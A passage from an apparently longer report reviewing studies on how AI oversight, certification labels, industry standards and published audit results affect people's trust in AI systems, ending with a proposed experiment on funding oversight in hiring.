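Gallup found the opposite relationship. Of people who favoured keeping rules for AI safety and data security, 30% trusted AI to make fair and unbiased decisions, compared with 56% of those who wanted to develop AI as quickly as possible. The two findings are broadly compatible, because people who distrust AI want more oversight and people who trust it tend to think there is enough already. Neither finding shows what happens to trust when an organisation sets up an office or gives it more staff.

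### Employees' trust in AI at work

Employees are more likely than the public to know what their organisation checks. Gillespie and colleagues surveyed people whose employers used AI. In advanced economies, 55% said somebody was accountable for overseeing the organisation's use of AI, and 52% said the organisation regularly monitored its AI systems. In emerging economies, the shares were 72% and 71%. These are employees' impressions, and a worker may not know about an audit team in another building or may wrongly assume that one exists.

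Trust in AI at work was highest in information technology and finance, at 62–67%, and employees there also reported the most organisational support for AI. Health care was near the bottom on both. But "support" included having an AI strategy and encouraging staff to use AI, as well as monitoring and accountability. People in technology and finance also use AI more, so oversight may have little to do with their higher trust.

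The researchers' models predict how often and how critically employees use AI at work, not how much they trust it. Employees who reported better governance used AI slightly less often and a little more critically. Those who trusted AI more used it less critically, and this link was about twice as strong as the one between governance and critical use.

An employer might not want its oversight to raise trust as much as possible. Two in three employees said they had relied on AI output without evaluating it. If recruiters heard about an audit and decided they no longer needed to read rejected applications, the employer would lose one of the checks the audit was supposed to test.

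### An experiment with invented companies

*Transparency and Public Communication Foster Trust in AI Companies* (Prissé, Mussagulova and Ho, 2025) reports a vignette experiment run in February 2024. The researchers asked 600 people in Singapore to rate short descriptions of invented AI companies, and measured how the ratings changed when details in the descriptions changed.

Each description had five features: how much the company explained about its AI, how it treated society and customers, which standards it followed, what data it used, and how well its technology handled complex situations. Each feature had three versions, giving 243 possible companies. Each participant rated 40 of them. The first 13 were practice, so the analysis covers 27 ratings per person, or 16,200 in total.

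| What the company does | Compared with | Change in trust rating |
|---|---|---|
| Fully explains how its AI works | No explanation | +1.82 |
| Explains selectively | No explanation | +0.87 |
| Considers the benefits to society and uses customers' feedback | Neither | +1.52 |
| Follows international industry standards | Its own standards | +0.62 |
| Follows national industry standards | Its own standards | +0.47 |
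| Builds technology that handles many complex situations | Standard situations only | +0.14 |

A company with the worst version of every feature scored about 2.9. Full explanations alone would have raised it to about 4.7.

The results on standards come closest to comparing internal and external oversight. People trusted a company more if its rules came from outside, and cared much less whether those rules were national or international. But having a standard is different from checking compliance with it. A company can sign up to an international standard and never test whether it complies, while another can write its own rules and have a strong audit team to enforce them.

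The large effect of explanations is also odd, because participants never saw one. Their trust rose after they read only that the company "provides full explanations", with nothing to show whether the explanations were accurate or whether an ordinary person could understand them.

Performance mattered surprisingly little. In a second part of the study, participants chose between pairs of companies that were otherwise average. When one company followed international standards and the other had technology that could handle many complex situations, 71% chose the company that followed standards. Even the weakest technology in the study worked in standard situations, so this doesn't prove that people ignore performance. A product that failed at its basic task might have lost their trust quickly.

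The participants came from Telegram groups that recruit people for experiments, and two-thirds had a tertiary education. The exact sizes may not hold elsewhere.

### Certification labels

Most people will never read an audit report, but they might notice a label showing that a system has passed an audit. *Certification Labels for Trustworthy AI* (Scharowski, Benk and colleagues, 2023) tested an existing label, the Digital Trust Label from a Swiss foundation. To earn it, a company must pass an outside audit against 35 criteria on security, data protection, reliability and fair treatment of users. An independent committee then checks the auditors' report. The label lasts three years, with two more audits in that time.

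The researchers interviewed 12 people and surveyed 302 others, a sample that matched the census. They described six uses of AI, three with low stakes (recommending music, planning a route and comparing prices) and three with high stakes (diagnosing illness, approving loans and hiring). The label significantly increased trust and willingness to use the AI in both low- and high-stakes cases, with a larger increase when the stakes were high.

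Comparing ratings with and without the label gives better evidence than asking people whether a label would help. But the same people gave both sets of ratings, so some could have guessed what the study was about and answered to match. They also rated only descriptions, and a person who says she would accept an AI diagnosis with a label on it might still ask for a doctor in practice.

In the interviews, a label eased worries about privacy and data protection but did less for doubts about whether the AI worked well. Interviewees said that a word like "fairness" can mean different things to different people. They strongly preferred independent audits to a company's own. Interviewees in *Bridging the Communication Gap* (Fischer, Wischnewski and colleagues, 2025), a study of another kind of AI label, were more divided, and some preferred self-certification. The label's credibility strongly affected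 trust in that study too.

Both studies suggest that an internal oversight office would have to overcome some suspicion. A company could let outsiders examine its audit team and publish the result, but neither study tested whether this would reduce it.

### When people hear that nobody can check

If oversight raises trust, learning that oversight is impossible should lower it. Wuttke, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Government*, tested this with 1,198 people in the UK. Each participant read three descriptions of government work, on taxes, welfare benefits and bail decisions. In some descriptions, human officials did the work. In others, AI did it with clear benefits, and some of these included a warning that the AI was hard to understand, hard to challenge, or hard to give up once the government depended on it.

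Without a warning, reading that AI made government more efficient raised participants' trust in government from 3.21 to 3.71 on a seven-point scale. The increase partly reflects how the researchers measured trust, because one of their two questions was whether the government could make "quick and good decisions".

Each of the three warnings lowered trust below its level for human officials, even though the descriptions still mentioned the benefits. The feeling of losing control rose from 4.14 with human officials to about 5.4. Between 66% and 71% of those who read a warning wanted the government to use less AI.

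The warning that AI is hard to understand is the most relevant here, because an oversight office can't assess a system that officials can't assess. But all three warnings had effects of similar size. People may have been reacting to bad news in general, and a warning about cost could have had the same effect. In a smaller test beforehand, participants who read the warning that AI was hard to understand agreed more that the government's decisions were difficult to scrutinise. They had understood the point, but that doesn't prove this was why their trust fell.

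The experiment supports one part of Atkinson's thinking, that people may lose trust when they realise nobody can vouch for a system. It doesn't show that adding an office would restore trust, since none of the descriptions included one. It also suggests an uncomfortable incentive for agencies, which may gain trust by advertising the benefits of their AI and keeping quiet about weak oversight, at least until somebody else tells the public.

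### Audit as a ritual

Michael Power, an accounting professor at the London School of Economics, described a related danger in his 1997 book *The Audit Society*. In the 1980s and 1990s, auditing in Britain spread from company accounts to hospitals, schools and universities, where auditors could seldom judge the work itself. An outsider who would struggle to judge a lecture can easily check that the university has a procedure for reviewing lectures and a file showing that staff followed it.

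Organisations then put their effort into procedures and files. Power called the result "rituals of verification", because this kind of audit can comfort people whether or not the work improves. When a scandal reveals that auditors missed something, people usually demand more auditing, so such failures may not weaken the practice.

AI seems especially susceptible to this, since reading a safety committee's minutes is much easier than testing a model. The outward signs of oversight can be misleading. JPMorgan had a separate review group, but that group approved the faulty London Whale model.

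Power's argument is a historical interpretation, and he did not measure how many audits are empty. Paperwork can also be useful, since checking records was enough to find the untested version in the release rule example. An audit becomes a ritual when no finding would change the result.

The experiments give some reason to think that people would trust a company because of an empty audit. Participants in Singapore trusted companies more for explanations they never saw, and people who rated the Digital Trust Label saw a label, not the results of an audit. The studies did not test this directly by putting the same label on a thorough audit and an empty one and seeing whether people who could look into the difference did so. If people respond mainly to the label, a company can gain as much trust from a cheap check as from an expensive one, and has little reason to pay for the expensive one.

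### What happens when people can see the results

The best reply to Power is that organisations should publish what the checkers find, so that people trust good systems more and bad ones less. An experiment by Erlei, Cau and colleagues (2026), *When Life Gives You AI*, offers some support. Its 330 participants each made 30 decisions about whether photographs of skin showed cancer, whether to approve loan applications, and whether hotel reviews were genuine. They earned a small bonus for every correct answer.

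For each decision, participants could answer themselves or hand it to one of ten simulated AI systems. Good systems gave the right answer 90% of the time and bad ones 15%. Depending on the group, three, six or nine of the ten were bad. Some participants saw only the systems' names, while others saw an accuracy label that was high for every good system and a third of the bad ones.

The label therefore resembled an imperfect audit that every good system passes and some bad ones pass too. The researchers' settings show how much it was worth:

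| Bad systems out of ten | Right answers from a system picked at random | Right answers from one with a high label |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 68% | 81% |
| 6 | 45% | 65% |
| 9 | 23% | 34% |

For example, when six systems are bad, four good systems and two bad ones have a high label. A participant who picks a system with a high label has a two-in-three chance of getting a good one, and so a 65% chance of a right answer.

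Based on earlier studies, the researchers expected people to get about 55% right on their own. With six bad systems, people should therefore do better by handing the decision to a system with a high label, but worse by handing it over without a label to go on. With nine, even a system with a high label does worse than the person.

The label did not significantly change how often people handed decisions to AI, but it did change which systems they chose. It cut the odds of choosing a bad system by about 90% when the pool had three bad systems, and by about 60% when it had six. Participants gave roughly one more right answer in every ten decisions. With nine bad systems, the label still helped people avoid some of them, but their results did not clearly improve.

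This is probably the most useful finding in these studies for anyone designing oversight, because it separates how much people trust AI from which AI they trust. Participants relied on AI about as much as before, but on better systems. A survey that asked only whether they trusted AI in general might have found no effect.

People still misjudged how much to trust the AI systems. When the pool contained nine bad systems, they handed over about a third of their decisions when they should have made almost all of them themselves. Another group saw both the accuracy of each system and the quality of its data, which together identified the one good system in their pool with certainty. Even with this information, they used AI for only 58% of decisions, although that system would have been right far more often than they were.

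Conditions were also more favorable than in real life. The labels were accurate, the results were simple numbers, and participants learned after each decision whether it was right. They could also choose another system, whereas a job applicant rejected by a hiring tool usually can't. A published audit helps a rejected applicant mainly if it leads the company to fix the tool or gives the applicant grounds to complain.

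Evidence from outside AI suggests that publishing results can also change the organisation being checked. Erlei and colleagues cite research showing that prominent hygiene grades improved restaurant kitchens and drew customers to cleaner restaurants. Public report cards in health care also gave providers a reason to avoid patients likely to make their results look worse. An AI developer could similarly train a model to do well on the published tests.

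A company that chooses what to publish will tend to leave out bad results. Disclosure therefore makes trust depend on performance only if someone else decides what the company must publish, or can at least see what it left out, and the White House accord requires neither.

### How to test the effect of funding

An experiment on funding would have to separate the reassurance of hearing about a bigger budget from the effect of the office finding any extra faults and getting them fixed.

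A large employer that uses the same hiring tool in a hundred branches could pick half of them at random and pay for more checking there. It would then tell applicants about the checks in half the branches in each group. Researchers would count the faults found and corrected, ask applicants how much they trusted the tool, and record how many asked for a human reviewer.

Power's worry would look justified if trust rose wherever applicants heard about the checks, regardless of how much the branch spent on them. If trust rose more in the branches with better-funded checks, the extra spending would have built trust that the tool deserved. The employer would have to run the experiment long enough to distinguish these results, because serious faults may be rare and applicants seldom learn why a tool rejected them.
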